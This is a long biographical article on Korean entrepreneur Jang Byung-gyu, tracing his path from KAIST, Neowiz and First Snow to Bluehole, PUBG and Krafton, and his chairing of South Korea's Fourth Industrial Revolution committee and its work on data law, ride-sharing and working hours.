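# Jang Byung-gyu: a career from KAIST and Neowiz to Krafton and South Korea's Fourth Industrial Revolution committee

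## From KAIST to Neowiz and the sale of First Snow, 1991 to 2006

Jang Byung-gyu (장병규, born in Daegu in 1973) is a South Korean software entrepreneur and investor. He chairs the board of Krafton, the listed game company that makes *PUBG: Battlegrounds*, an online shooting game in which the last survivor wins. From 2017 he was also the first chair of the Presidential Committee on the Fourth Industrial Revolution, which worked on data, regulation and AI policy under President Moon Jae-in. By then he had been starting software companies for twenty years. In the first ten, his companies made a tool for getting online, a chat service and a search engine, and he moved into games only in the second ten. Krafton spells his name Byung-Gyu Chang in English, and newspapers also print Jang Byung-kyu and Jang Byeong-gyu.

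Cho and Lee (2022), in *Krafton founder*, an interview for The Korea Economic Daily, describe Jang as a rare serial entrepreneur in a country dominated by chaebol, family-owned conglomerates such as Samsung and Hyundai. Jang co-founded his first company in 1997, the year of the Asian financial crisis, when South Korea ran short of foreign currency, the government borrowed from the International Monetary Fund and several chaebol went bankrupt. In the recovery, small internet firms benefited from the rapid spread of household broadband and from KOSDAQ, a stock market opened in 1996 for younger companies, where founders could sell shares. Enthusiasm for these firms peaked in early 2000. Digital Contents' *DC업계 경영환경 진단*, a trade-magazine article from a few years later, describes a time when the start-up Saerom Technology had a higher market value than Hyundai Motor and some people hailed start-ups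 as the alternative to the chaebol system.

### KAIST and the doctorate

Jang graduated early from Daegu Science High School and in 1991 entered KAIST (the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology), a state-founded research university. He earned a bachelor's degree in computer science in 1995 and a master's in 1997.

Jang told contestants at a start-up competition in Seoul in October 2026 that he had first thrown himself into mathematics, but changed course when he came up against his limits in the subject. *장병규 크래프톤 의장 "익숙한 영역 벗어나야 새로운 가능성 열린다"* (곽, 2026) reports that he learned from this that opening up new possibilities sometimes means giving something up. After the change he put his time into student clubs and software development, and he described those years of practice as the basis of his later growth. He was speaking to would-be founders more than thirty years later, so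 his account is better evidence of how he now explains the choice than of how it felt at the time.

Published profiles disagree about whether Jang finished a doctorate. Kang, in *[People人] Market Cap 30 Trillion 'Midas Touch' Jang Byeong-gyu*, writing shortly before Krafton's 2021 stock market listing, says he completed both a master's and a doctorate at KAIST. Asia Economy's *Those Who Invested in the Passion to Change the World* also says he has a PhD, but Kang wrote for the same newspaper, so this adds little further evidence. Krafton's list of directors describes Jang as a "Ph.D. Candidate in Computer Science, KAIST". It lists the chief executive, Changhan Kim, as having a "Ph.D." in the same subject from the same university, so the difference is unlikely to be a slip of wording. Krafton also has no obvious reason to understate its chairman's education. Jang probably began a doctorate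 and did not complete it.

### Neowiz

Eight friends founded Neowiz in 1997. One of them, Na Sung-kyun, became the company's president and largest shareholder. He had studied business at Seoul National University and then, according to KoreaWho's *Na Sung-kyun*, management science at KAIST. Jang was chief technology officer and head of the internet business, according to Yoon (2017) in *'Serial entrepreneurs' pioneer IT industry*. Later profiles tend to credit only one founder. Cho and Lee list the chat service SayClub among the start-ups that Jang founded, while KoreaWho presents Na as the entrepreneur known for it. Yoon writes only that Jang contributed to SayClub's success, which is fairer.

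The company's first product, LiveCAST, delivered news, weather and other information chosen by subscribers. Too few people had cheap and simple internet access for it to make money, so Neowiz survived by writing software for internet service providers in Korea and Europe. In April 1998 it introduced OneClick, which made access simpler by connecting a computer to the internet with a single click. Neowiz charged users by the length of the connection. OneClick brought in about 90% of the company's revenue in 2000. By 2002 its share had fallen below 12%, because households with broadband had no use for it.

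SayClub, an online community with live chat, opened in July 1999. It gained a million users within three months and three million within a year, but it was free, and advertising did not cover its costs. In November 2000 Neowiz added avatars, small cartoon figures that represented users in the chat. Chatting stayed free, but users could buy clothes and accessories to make their avatars look different from everyone else's. Each extra copy of an item cost Neowiz almost nothing to supply, so the site did not need every user to pay. Sales passed $330,000 in the first month.

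Kang calls this the world's first paid avatar service but does not compare it with services elsewhere. Graphical chat programs in the United States had avatars by the mid-1990s, so Neowiz was at most the first to charge for them in this way. Kang also puts sales at 13 billion won but does not say over what period. At the first month's pace, a full year's sales would have been under 5 billion won, so either sales grew fast or the figure covers more than a year.

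Kang describes the avatar success before the stock market listing, but Neowiz joined KOSDAQ in June 2000, five months before it sold its first avatar. Investors were buying shares in a company whose main product, OneClick, was about to lose its market and whose popular chat site lost money. According to Kang, Jang's shares were worth 40 billion won at the offer price. This wealth was only on paper, and KOSDAQ lost most of its value during 2000. Still, 40 billion won was more than the entire sale price of First Snow, Jang's next company, six years later.

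When the avatar business slowed, partly because people with digital cameras preferred to show their own photographs, Neowiz asked SayClub's users what they wanted, and they said more fun. The company bought a game developer in 2001, added board games to SayClub in 2002 and opened a separate game portal, Pmang, in August 2003. By that November, Pmang was the most visited game portal in the country.

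This was a shorter step for an internet company than it may seem. *한국 온라인게임 산업의 형성 매카니즘 분석* (위, 2002), a study of how the Korean online game industry formed, examines supporting infrastructure to explain why Korea took to online games while Japan, then the world's largest video game producer, lagged behind. Online games run on ordinary PCs instead of dedicated consoles, and hundreds to hundreds of thousands of players exchange data with the maker's servers at once. A studio that cannot design servers will therefore struggle, however good its games are. Neowiz had been running a live chat service for millions of people since 1999.

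Na, who had stepped back from management in 2001 and then done military service, returned as chief executive in March 2005 and bet the company on games. 권's trade-magazine profile from that spring, *네오위즈 사장 나성균*, describes the plan. Neowiz would put games at the centre of all its internet business and direct people and money to them. After looking at NHN, the owner of the search portal Naver, and its rival Daum, Na had concluded that Korean games could win markets abroad but Korean internet services no longer could. The search business that Neowiz had launched at the start of the year would become a separate company, and Neowiz would in effect withdraw from it.

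Jang left that same year and founded a search company. This appears to be the planned spin-off, since the subject and date both fit, although 권 names neither Jang nor First Snow. Yoon also links his departure to Neowiz's turn towards game portals. Jang gave a more personal explanation in the 2026 speech, saying that he had enjoyed making things with colleagues and had left after roughly ten years (it was nearer eight) to look for new possibilities. The two accounts are compatible. Neowiz also benefited from the decision, and its profits more than doubled in 2005.

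### First Snow

The new company's Korean name was Cheotnun (첫눈), which means "first snow". It also used the spelling 1noon, since *noon* approximates the Korean word for snow. Jang was chief executive. The chief technology officer was Shin Jung-ho, another KAIST computer scientist, who tells the engineers' side of the story in LY Corporation's *Sincerity Will Always Get Through* (2025). Shin had wanted to work on AI, but a single training run of the neural network he built as an undergraduate took a week. He decided nobody could make a living that way and switched to natural language processing and search in graduate school, around 1996. Later, while working on search engines at a research institute, he met others who wanted to build their own.

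Their ranking method was called Snow Rank. The Investor's *[DECODED] The men behind Naver's dizzying success* (2017) says only that the engine put the most relevant results first, as most search engines now do, and that people in the business thought this highly advanced for its time. That is too little to judge how original the method was. Several companies tried to buy the start-up, which is better evidence of the method's quality. The Investor reports that Google was among those interested. Shin confirms several offers but names only Naver.

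According to Shin, the team had wanted to beat Naver but gave up after realizing how hard it is to overtake a market leader and how much capital the attempt takes. *DC기업실적분석*, a trade review of company results, puts NHN's search advertising revenue for 2005 at 173.2 billion won, slightly more than double the 2004 figure. NHN's *No. 1 Korean Game, Internet Company Targeting U.S. Market* (2006), a press release from the month after the sale, gives the company's share of Korean searches as nearly 70% and its market value as more than $5 billion.

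Many of Naver's founders had been Shin's seniors at university, and they helped persuade the team to sell. Jang, quoted in The Investor by way of ZDNet Korea, stressed that Naver's management had promised before the deal to keep trying to enter the global market, however many times it failed. Naver had already failed once, closing its Japanese portal in 2005 after four years. Jang's team had left a company whose president had written off internet services as an export, and within about a year it sold itself to one that promised to keep exporting them. Shin liked to compare the alliance between Jang and Naver's founder, Lee Hae-jin, to the Peach Garden oath, in which three heroes of a classic Chinese novel swear brotherhood.

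NHN bought First Snow for 35 billion won in June 2006. The Investor reports that the sale came within six months of the company's founding, so First Snow would have started in the last days of 2005 at the earliest. Yoon and Kang both say it was founded in 2005 and sold the following year, and an interval of about a year is more consistent with Neowiz's plans in the spring of 2005.

Kang puts the initial investment at 5 billion won and the return at seven times that in one year. This is the return for the company as a whole, not for Jang personally. Yoon reports that Jang gave 30% of his shares, worth an estimated 10.5 billion won, to about 60 employees, an average of 175 million won each. Since 10.5 billion is exactly 30% of the full price of 35 billion won, Yoon's figures are consistent only if Jang owned practically the whole company, or if the 30% refers to the company's shares rather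 than his own. Either way, 24.5 billion won remained for everyone else, a little under five times the original investment before tax, which is still an excellent return for one year. During the slump after 2000, Saerom had bought Freechal, one of the country's leading internet communities, for 25 billion won.

The price was small for NHN, equal to ten or eleven weeks of its 2005 search advertising revenue. This also casts doubt on the view, which The Investor attributes to market watchers, that Naver's search business took off after it acquired First Snow. Naver's search revenue had doubled in the year before the deal, and Shin himself says that Naver already dominated the Korean market, so First Snow may have improved the search engine but did not make Naver the leader.

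### The engineers after the sale

Naver immediately put Shin in charge of its search division, and the existing staff objected to having an outsider over them. The two groups had different programming languages and habits. Shin had to decide which language to drop and which team leaders to remove, and he remembers it as one of the hardest periods of his life. How much of Snow Rank survived in Naver's code after that is unclear, but the people involved are easier to trace.

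Naver tried Japan again with a new subsidiary, Naver Japan, which LY Corporation's *History* dates to November 2007. Shin ran its corporate planning from July 2008, according to LY Corporation's *Jungho Shin*. Naver again aimed to build the leading search engine and again failed, this time against Yahoo Japan and Google. The team turned instead to Naver Matome, a site where users collected links and notes on a theme, which opened in 2009. After the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011, Shin concluded that people needed a better way to reach one another in a disaster, and the team built a messaging app, LINE, in a month and a half. It launched that June and passed 300 million subscribers in 2013.

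In remarks that Naver published in November 2025, Lee Hae-jin listed the merger with 1noon, the expansion into Japan and the success of LINE as one sequence, and as an example of how a company of Naver's size survives by joining forces with others. The merger contributed to LINE through the people it brought to Naver, not through the search engine. Colleagues at Naver doubted that a team that had only worked on search could make a messenger, and Shin credits the speed of the work to the projects the team had previously launched and abandoned. None of these accounts mentions Jang having a part in LINE. By the time Naver set up its second Japanese company, he had founded the game developer Bluehole.

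## Bluehole, PUBG and early-stage investing, 2007 to 2018

Jang founded Bluehole Studio in March 2007 with game developers who had left NCSoft, one of South Korea's largest game companies and the maker of the Lineage series. CafeBiz's *Krafton đã lớn lên từ PUBG như thế nào?* (2026) gives the company's recorded founding date as 26 March. The studio set out to make a massively multiplayer online game, in which thousands of players share one world that runs around the clock on the maker's servers. Such games take years to build and earn almost nothing until they open. Bluehole's first, TERA, opened in 2011.

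Unlike the developers, Jang did not know how to make such a game. In 2022 he told Cho and Lee that he had been surprised by how different games were from his earlier internet businesses, because an online game "encompasses all aspects of art". He contributed money and ten years' experience of starting software companies. Kang puts the initial investment at 30 billion won, six times what had gone into First Snow, but does not say how much of it was Jang's. At most 24.5 billion won remained from the sale of First Snow after the employees had their share, so the rest must have come from Jang's Neowiz wealth or other investors.

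In Yoon's September 2017 interview, *Past failures and endurance can make success*, Jang said that six or seven people at Bluehole called themselves co-founders. He said he always tried to start companies with others because doing it alone was too hard.

### The dispute with NCSoft

NCSoft accused former employees of taking confidential material about Lineage III, the game they had been developing, when they left. A Korean court convicted five of them in June 2009, and a sixth conviction followed in December. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions in April 2012. According to GamesIndustry.biz's *TERA developers guilty of stealing Lineage III assets*, the product director, who had left first and asked the others to join him, received 18 months in prison and a manager received eight months, both suspended for two years. Two other people received fines of 10 million and 7 million won. *Lineage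 lawsuits and more, this week in Korean news* (Caoili, 2012) adds that the manager was acquitted at first but lost on NCSoft's appeal. It also mentions "jail time", but people with suspended sentences normally stay out of prison unless they offend again.

NCSoft also sued Bluehole itself for 6.5 billion won in damages. It won the first trial and lost the second, and the final decision was pending when the criminal case ended. Some reports confused the two cases. GamesIndustry.biz reported that NCSoft had won the whole dispute, while *Korean Supreme Court Finds Bluehole Innocent, Three Employees Guilty* (2012), on the fan site MMO Fallout, reported that the Supreme Court had cleared the company. The MMO Fallout report also mentions payments of two billion won, which do not match the small fines in the other reports. Engadget's *Korean court confirms guilty verdict in TERA criminal trial* warns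 that the two specialist sites it relied on cited no source. Caoili and GamesIndustry.biz each drew on one of those sites, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

The convictions were for leaks of secrets by people who joined Bluehole. Engadget refers to "the team that turned Lineage III assets into TERA", but the reported verdicts do not establish that this happened. None of these reports names Jang as a defendant. Still, the dispute grew out of how he had started the company, with a group who already worked together at a competitor. When Bluehole later wanted more teams, it bought the companies that employed them.

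### TERA and the difficult years

Bluehole opened an American subsidiary in 2008, three years before it had a game to sell. The subsidiary, later renamed En Masse Entertainment, published TERA in North America in 2012. This was an expensive commitment for a studio without revenue. Jang told Yoon in 2017 that the company had kept investing in the American market for nine years, although it had struggled to survive.

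Accounts of TERA's reception differ. Yoon calls the launch successful and says the failures came later. Kang blames the game's poor performance for a restructuring in which Bluehole laid off 20% of its staff. Both may be right, because an online game can attract many players at launch and still not earn back four years of salaries. TERA kept enough players for the PC version to stay open until 2022, but Kang describes Bluehole before PUBG as a small or medium-sized developer that barely avoided losses.

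Kang attributes the company's survival to Jang's ideas about people. Economists traditionally list land, labour and capital as what a business needs for production. Jang argued that these constrain a start-up less than an established company, and that people are what a start-up cannot do without. He regarded them as "talent", not "workers". The difference seems to be that a company can replace a worker's hours with someone else's, but cannot easily replace a talented person's judgement or the habits of a team that has already made a game together. A developer of Bluehole's size had little chance of competing with NCSoft or Nexon to hire such people one at a time, but it could buy a small studio that was short of money and get the whole team at once.

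Jang also thought talented people should work for themselves as much as for the company. He told Yoon that employees raised their own market value by adding to their portfolios, and that the company could only encourage them to do so "on a completely voluntary basis". This approach suits people whose games succeed. But an employee who had spent four years on TERA and then lost their job in the restructuring, when money ran short, had one disappointing game to show the next employer.

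Bluehole bought at least five studios in a little over a year, starting with L-Time Games in January 2014. In January 2015 it announced the purchase of Maui Games and Ginno Games. Ginno later made PUBG. In April 2015 Bluehole announced the purchase of two mobile game makers, Pnix and Squall. Some of these teams came from Jang's circle. Maui's founder had run business development at Neowiz, and Squall's founder had been one of Neowiz's first members. Bluehole put Maui into liquidation in January 2017 and kept nine of its staff. Krafton closed Squall in 2020 after internal conflicts.

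### Kim Chang-han and PUBG

Ginno Games belonged to Kim Chang-han (also written Changhan Kim), who is now Krafton's chief executive. Kim had worked in games since 2000. KoreaGameDesk reports that two of his start-ups failed before Ginno, and that he called this period the "darkest time in my life". Around 2014 he had to lay off a third of Ginno's staff because its latest game had sold badly, and about 60 people remained when Bluehole bought the company.

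After the sale, Kim approached Brendan Greene, an Irish designer known as PlayerUnknown. Greene had modified other companies' games to create battle royale matches, named after a Japanese novel and film, and Kim offered him the chance to build a complete game around the idea. In PUBG, 100 players land on an island, search for weapons and fight until one player or team is left. Bluehole released it in early access in March 2017, so customers could buy and play the unfinished game while the developers completed it.

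The game was demanding to run because the servers had to track 100 people moving and shooting in the same place. By September 2017 more than a million people were playing at once. Jang, a computer scientist, considered the server technology one of the game's main strengths. He told Yoon that Korea had an advantage because many of its best software and network engineers, including Kim, had gone into games since the internet boom of the late 1990s, while the best in North America wanted to work for companies like Google and Microsoft.

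Bluehole had hoped to sell 800,000 copies of PUBG a year at best, but it sold more than 10 million in under six months. By July 2021, according to Kang, PC and console sales had passed 75 million. The mobile version, released in 2018, had reached a billion downloads by then, but it was free to download, so this number is not comparable with the sales.

Tencent, the Chinese internet and games company, tried to buy Bluehole in 2017. Son writes in *Videogame developer Bluehole's chairman recognized by South Korean government* that Bluehole declined and that Tencent reportedly invested $61 million instead. Korean reports later gave a similar figure, 70 billion won, as the price of a 1.5% stake. In April 2018 Tencent was planning to spend 500 billion won on another 10%. At these prices, the company was worth about 5 trillion won.

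Tencent was also useful as a partner in China. One of its studios developed the mobile version of PUBG. Jang complained to Yoon that Chinese authorities had avoided approving Korean games since South Korea decided to deploy an American missile defence system. He asked the Korean government to intervene because private companies could not solve the problem.

In September 2017 Bluehole renamed Kim's studio PUBG Corporation. In November 2018 it placed this company, the original Bluehole team and the other studios under a new parent, Krafton, whose name refers to the craft guilds of the Middle Ages. Each studio was meant to keep its own identity and speciality, as in a guild. Inven Global's *[G-Star 2019] Krafton Declares that They Will Be Together* describes the group's message about learning from failure at a Korean games fair a year later. The article calls such sayings clichés, but finds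 them more convincing from people who have failed many times and then succeeded. The absence of studios that failed and closed also makes such sayings easier to believe.

### How much of the success was Jang's

According to 곽, Jang said in his speech to start-up founders in October 2026 that trial and error with TERA in North America had helped him understand foreign markets, and that this became the basis for judging PUBG's prospects abroad. ZDNet Korea's account of the speech agrees.

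The 2017 interview supports part of this. The years in North America did help Bluehole decide where and how to sell PUBG. Jang said the idea of selling it through Steam, the world's largest online shop for PC games, came from foreign employees at the American subsidiary. Steam was still relatively unfamiliar in Korea. Without TERA, Bluehole would have had no American subsidiary, and a Korean studio on its own might have released the game through a domestic portal first.

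They did not help the company foresee how many people would buy the game. It had hoped for 800,000 sales a year and got 10 million in six months. Jang said at the time that the company had never expected such success and had been sure only that it was making and releasing the game in the right way. In the same interview he quoted Steve Jobs's remark that you can connect the dots only by looking backwards. The remark also applies to Jang's own account of TERA, since nobody would now describe that game as preparation for PUBG if PUBG had sold 800,000 copies.

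Kim and Greene contributed more to the game itself than Jang did. Greene had worked out the rules, and Kim saw that they could support a standalone game, found Greene and led the development. Jang's contribution came earlier. He helped keep Bluehole in business for ten years, bought Kim's studio when it was weak and let Kim try something new despite his poor commercial record. Kang attributes PUBG to this trust in employees. But Jang presumably also trusted the founders of Maui and Squall, two of whom he knew from Neowiz, and their studios closed. Jang's trust gave Kim the opportunity, but it does not explain why his game succeeded when theirs did not.

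Jang's own explanation leaves more room for luck. He told Cho and Lee that if a company is diligent about making good games, it is "bound to make a hit product once in a while". Suppose each game independently has a 5% chance of becoming a hit. A company that made only one game would almost certainly fail, while the chance of at least one hit would be about 23% with five games and 40% with ten. Buying studios improved Bluehole's odds, but "bound to" is too strong, since even ten games would more likely than not produce no hit. The company also has to survive until the hit arrives, and Bluehole barely did. The size of PUBG's success owed much to luck, and Jang deserves credit mainly for the fact that Bluehole was still trying new games in its tenth year.

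### BonAngels

Jang applied similar reasoning to other people's companies through BonAngels, an early-stage venture capital firm. The dates given for its founding range from 2006 to 2012. Cho and Lee give 2007, the year Bluehole was founded, while Yoon writes that Jang established the firm with two partners in 2010. The dates may refer to different steps, since investors often start with their own money, then set up a company and later raise a fund from outsiders. For the firm itself, 2010 is the best supported date, because Yoon's article is based on an interview with Jang and mentions the partners.

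Investment at this stage, known as seed investment, usually goes to a few founders with a plan or a prototype and little or no revenue. The investor buys a minority of the shares and waits until another company buys the start-up or it lists on a stock market. In an invented example, an investor pays 300 million won for 10% of a start-up. The start-up later raises money twice by issuing new shares, and each time the new investors end up with 20% of the company. The first investor's stake shrinks to 8% and then to 6.4%. If a buyer then pays 100 billion won for the start-up, that stake brings in 6.4 billion won, about 21 times the original investment. That would cover 20 investments of the same size, even if the other 19 were worthless.

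Seed investors therefore expect most of their companies to fail or return little, much as Jang expected of games. But they can lose no more than they invest, and they do not have to pay a start-up's salaries while it struggles. Bluehole had to pay its studios' staff, but it owned all of Ginno Games when PUBG succeeded, whereas a seed investor would have held a small and shrinking share. It could also offer Kim an American office with experience of selling games abroad, help that most investors cannot give a start-up.

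PUBG therefore does not show how good Jang was at seed investing. Judging that would require the results of all BonAngels' investments, including the failures, and the profiles that call him a successful investor do not include them. Kang traces Jang's nickname, "Midas touch", to First Snow, a company Jang ran himself. By July 2022 Jang was an adviser to BonAngels and still chairman of Krafton, with 14.4% of its shares. He told Cho and Lee that he would run a game company for the rest of his life.

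## Chairing the Presidential Committee on the Fourth Industrial Revolution

In September 2017, six months after PUBG went on sale, Jang became the first chair of the Presidential Committee on the Fourth Industrial Revolution (the 4IR Committee) while remaining chairman of Bluehole. The fourth industrial revolution is so called because it follows three driven by steam, electricity and computers. In it, devices send data over the internet, AI analyses the data, and companies build new products on the results. The Japan Science and Technology Agency's *South Korea's Science and Technology* (2024) traces how the phrase caught on in South Korea. The World Economic Forum made it the theme of its annual meeting in January 2016. That March, Google's program AlphaGo beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one at the board game Go, though most Koreans had expected Lee to win. Candidates in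 the 2017 presidential election then used the phrase in their pledges and debates.

President Moon Jae-in created the committee by decree in August 2017. A decree does not need a vote in the National Assembly, so the government could quickly set up the committee and a later president could quickly abolish it.

### Members and powers

The committee began with 25 members. According to Son, 20 were civilians, including Jang and the head of the start-up support group Startup Alliance, and five were government officials. Other ministries could attend when a discussion concerned them. After Jang left, the third-term committee had a similar balance, with 20 civilians and six officials, Bu reports in *4th Industrial Revolution Committee 3rd Term Launches*.

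The committee was supposed to discuss national strategy and review each ministry's plans and results, in areas ranging from data and networks to welfare and education. It could approve a strategy or recommend a change in the law, but only the National Assembly could pass laws, and only the ministries could rewrite their own rules and spend their own budgets. The ministries wrote even the government's main plan in this field, the *People-Centered Plan for the Fourth Industrial Revolution*. A Japanese translation of the plan (2017) names them jointly as its authors.

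Under Jang, the committee was closer to an advisory body than a decision-making one, because its decisions took effect only when a ministry or the National Assembly acted on them. In 2021 a committee official called it a "deliberative and decision-making body", according to Asia Economy's *Launch of the 4th Industrial Revolution Committee 4th Term*. Shin Yun-sik, a former telecoms executive, called it "nothing more than an advisory arm of the Ministry of Science and ICT" in *Expand — not dismantle — the committee*, a 2022 newspaper column, though he was arguing for a stronger committee and had reason to exaggerate.

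Son writes that the State Council, South Korea's cabinet, appointed Jang on 16 August 2017. That is more likely the day the cabinet approved the committee itself, since its meetings started only on 26 September. Some accounts end his tenure in late 2019, but he probably served until February 2020. Ryu's *Professor Yoon Sung-ro of Seoul National University Appointed as Chair* reports that on 13 February Moon's spokesman said Yoon, an AI and data specialist, would take over the next day. Jang therefore held the post for almost two and a half years.

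### Regulation hackathons and the data laws

The committee adapted the hackathon, normally an event at which programmers build something in a day or two, for disputes over rules. It chose a disputed rule that stood in the way of a new product or service, then invited the companies that wanted a change, the groups that opposed it and the ministry in charge of the rule. They talked, usually over two days, until they agreed on a text or at least established where they still disagreed. The ministry then had to turn any agreement into a new regulation or a bill. The committee could not force anyone to attend or a ministry to follow up.

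The committee made the most progress on personal data. *개인정보, 가명정보, 익명정보에 관한 4개국 법제 비교분석* (2018), a comparison of data law in four jurisdictions, uses the example of an X-ray with no name or patient number. If the X-ray counts as personal data, a hospital needs the patient's consent to give it to a company developing diagnostic AI, and the company may have to give up. The article argues that the risk of identifying the patient is low, because nobody keeps a searchable database of X-rays as the authorities do of fingerprints, while automated diagnosis of lung cancer would be very valuable. The EU, Japan and the United States had opened legal routes for such uses, but South Korea had tended to treat even data that could hardly identify anyone as personal.

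The proposed solution was a category between personal and anonymous data, called pseudonymised data. For example, a hospital could replace each patient's name and registration number with a code and store the list matching codes to names separately. A researcher could then follow patient 7F31 from one visit to the next without knowing who the patient is. The records would not be anonymous, because someone who obtained the list, or who knew enough about the patient from elsewhere, could work out the name. A table showing only how many patients in each age group had lung cancer would normally be anonymous, but it would be useless for training a diagnostic system.

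People disagreed about how freely companies should be able to use the middle category, and the disagreement was over values. Two lawyers put the opposing cases in *인공지능 시대에 개인정보보호의 새로운 패러다임*, a collection on data protection in the age of AI. Koo Tae-eon argued that companies should have to get consent in advance only for sensitive or identifying information and should be free to use the rest. Kim Bo-ra-mi answered that people's control over their own data was not a matter for deregulation. She cited Edward Snowden's disclosures of mass surveillance and Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that used Facebook data for political campaigns, as evidence of the risks to a democracy without that control.

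The committee held two hackathons on the subject in the first half of 2018. According to *가명 데이터 활용연구*, a study of how organisations use pseudonymised data, participants worked towards agreement on the plan to bring the concept of pseudonymised data into Korean law. Block Media, a trade site, reported that the committee then divided data into real-name, pseudonymised and anonymous, and proposed letting companies, public bodies and universities analyse the last two. The committee still had to ask the National Assembly to change the privacy law.

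Legislation took much longer than the talks. The committee approved a strategy for the data industry in June 2018, and Choi writes in *The 'Data Highway' Mentioned by Moon Takes One and a Half Years* that it took another year and a half to give the strategy a legal basis. In January 2020 the Assembly passed the Data 3 Acts, which amended the laws on personal information, credit information and online services. The acts allow organisations to use pseudonymised data without consent for statistics, scientific research and public archives. They do not give general permission to analyse the data, but "scientific research" can include research by companies, so Koo's side and Kim's continued to argue over what the phrase covers.

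The committee deserves some of the credit it claims for the groundwork. But the idea of pseudonymised data came from the EU's data protection regulation, which took effect in May 2018, and Korean companies that dealt with Europe had to adapt to it anyway. South Korea would probably have adopted something similar without the hackathons. They helped by getting opponents to agree on the categories before the Assembly began arguing about the bills.

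### Taxis and Tada

The committee made the sharing economy its first mission in late 2017, according to Hong's December 2018 column *Afraid of sharing*. Ride-sharing was the hardest part. Companies wanted to match drivers with passengers through an app, and taxi drivers saw this as unlicensed competition. The taxi industry stayed out of the committee's talks, and the committee finished its first year without properly examining the policy. Jang said of the country's progress: "We are running, but developed economies and multinationals are flying."

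Privacy groups had more to lose by staying away from the data talks than the taxi industry did by staying away from the ride-sharing talks. If privacy groups had boycotted a data hackathon, the companies and the ministry would have written the definitions without them. Taxi drivers already had the law on their side, and ride-sharing companies could not expand without an agreement. Because attendance was voluntary, the taxi industry's best move was to stay away.

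The taxi industry had other ways to apply pressure. Hong reports that 250,000 licensed drivers protested against a carpool service planned by Kakao, the owner of the country's leading chat app, saying that it threatened their livelihoods and those of a million family members. Hyundai Motor withdrew 5 billion won from another carpool company after the taxi industry threatened to stop buying its cars. On 28 December 2018 the heads of four taxi associations boycotted a meeting called by the government and the ruling party (Aju Daily, 2018). The associations refused the ruling party just as they had refused Jang, even though the party had seats in the Assembly and he did not, so a more skilful chair would probably not have done much better.

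Hong suggested that the government allow carpooling and deregulate taxi fares in return. That might have changed the drivers' minds, but the committee did not control fares and could not offer it. In March 2019, politicians and the industry reached a compromise that restricted carpools to weekday commuting hours. According to Bu's *The Last Remaining Carpool's Appeal*, Poolus, a carpool service with a million users, had closed by June 2020, and only one carpool company was left.

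Tada, a service run by VCNC, sent passengers an 11-seat van with a driver. It relied on an exception that let rental companies supply drivers with larger vans. Taxi drivers called it an illegal taxi service. A court acquitted Tada's executives in February 2020, but in March the National Assembly amended the transport law to limit the exception largely to tourism. Although the amendment also created a licence for platform operators, VCNC could not continue its main service, Tada Basic, and stopped it on 11 April. The transport ministry described the amendment as a "Mobility Innovation Act" that would bring platform services into the legal system (MOLIT, 2020), while critics called it the Tada Ban Act.

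Although the Assembly passed the amendment a month after Jang had left office, he apologised on Facebook on 4 May 2020, both as a citizen and as the former chair, for failing to prevent the outcome. He also urged readers to demand that the ministry bring Tada back. Bu quotes the post in *Former 4th Industrial Revolution Committee Chairman Jang Byung-kyu*. Jang argued that people had voluntarily chosen a service that cost more than a taxi. This is good evidence that passengers found Tada better, but it does not answer the drivers the committee had needed to persuade, who objected that passengers would gain at their expense.

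### The October 2019 recommendations and the 52-hour week

On 25 October 2019 the committee published recommendations to the government. These covered work, education, particular industries, data and AI, and their common theme was talent. The committee argued that the people who drive innovation differ from the workers for whom the labour laws were written, because companies judge innovators by results rather than hours. Jang had run Bluehole on a similar distinction between "talent" and "workers". The committee wanted policy to reflect this distinction by giving universities more autonomy and making the limit on working hours more flexible.

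Moon's government had recently cut the maximum working week from 68 hours to 52, made up of 40 regular hours and 12 of overtime. The limit applied to large companies from July 2018 and was due to reach companies with 50 to 299 employees in January 2020. The World Economic Forum's *South Korea has limited a working week to 52 hours* (2018) reports that executives who broke the rule could face two years in prison. Jang objected to applying one limit to everyone. He thought the state was taking away the right to work from people at start-ups who might want to work longer to finish a product or build up skills.

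The government's case for the limit rested on how long Koreans already worked. *휴식 있는 삶을 위한 일과 삶 균형의 실현*, a brief for the Korea Labor Institute (안주엽 and colleagues, 2017), gives an average of 2,069 hours for 2016, compared with 1,763 across the mostly rich countries of the OECD and 1,363 in Germany. Koreans worked 306 hours more than the OECD average, or over seven and a half 40-hour weeks. Moon said the limit would reduce deaths from overwork, industrial accidents and drowsy driving. The OECD's *Good jobs for all in a changing world of work* (2020) found that more than one in ten Koreans worked 60 hours a week.

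Unions opposed even indirect ways around the 52-hour limit, such as the flexible-hours system, which lets employers exceed it in busy weeks if the average over a longer period stays within the rules. In November 2018 the Korean Confederation of Trade Unions and allied groups protested outside the presidential office against plans to extend the averaging period. Their statement, *노동자 과로사 조장하는 탄력적 근로시간제 확대 추진 당장 멈춰라* (2018), says the plans would encourage death from overwork. Capping the average limits workers' total hours but still allows several very long weeks in a row.

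Jang's argument works best for people with a large share in the result, such as a start-up's first employees. The limit did not apply to founders who ran their own companies, because they were not employees. For most other people, it is hard to tell whether they work late because they want to or because their employer expects it. A developer who goes home on time while the rest of the team stays until midnight may be passed over for the next promotion, and a rule that applies to everyone removes that pressure. An exemption for "talent" would also need a definition, and employers would have an incentive to make it broad. Jang was chairman of a game company, in an industry known for long hours before a release, so he had experience that was useful to the committee but also an interest in the outcome.

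The government did soften the rule, though it is not clear that Jang was the reason. Before the rule applied to smaller companies, a presidential secretary said the government was considering a grace period for them, according to *S. Korea mulls supplementary measures to soft land 52-hour workweek for SMEs* (2019). Ministers later widened the special circumstances in which companies could exceed the limit, and the two main union federations sued over this on 19 February 2020, five days after Jang's successor took office. *Special Extended Working Hours, Ultimately Legal Dispute*, by Kim, Lee and Kim, reports that the unions said the change nullified the 52-hour system. Exceptions to the limit were still in dispute in August 2026. The Korea Times' *Labor unions slam alleged gov't move to ease 52-hour workweek rules* (2026) reports that both federations promised to block an exemption for some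 white-collar workers at a planned chip cluster in Gwangju. This exemption is close to the kind Jang had wanted.

### AI policy

Under Jang, the committee treated AI mainly as an industry to build. It chose data, networks and AI, together called "DNA", as priorities for government support, and Moon later credited it for this. In November 2018, it held a conference in Seoul with the Ministry of Science and ICT. The ministry's announcement, *세계 인공지능 석학·리더들, 11월 29일 한국에 온다* (2018), listed 18 speakers from seven countries, including Terry Sejnowski, a neuroscientist who helped develop neural networks, and William Dally of the chip company Nvidia.

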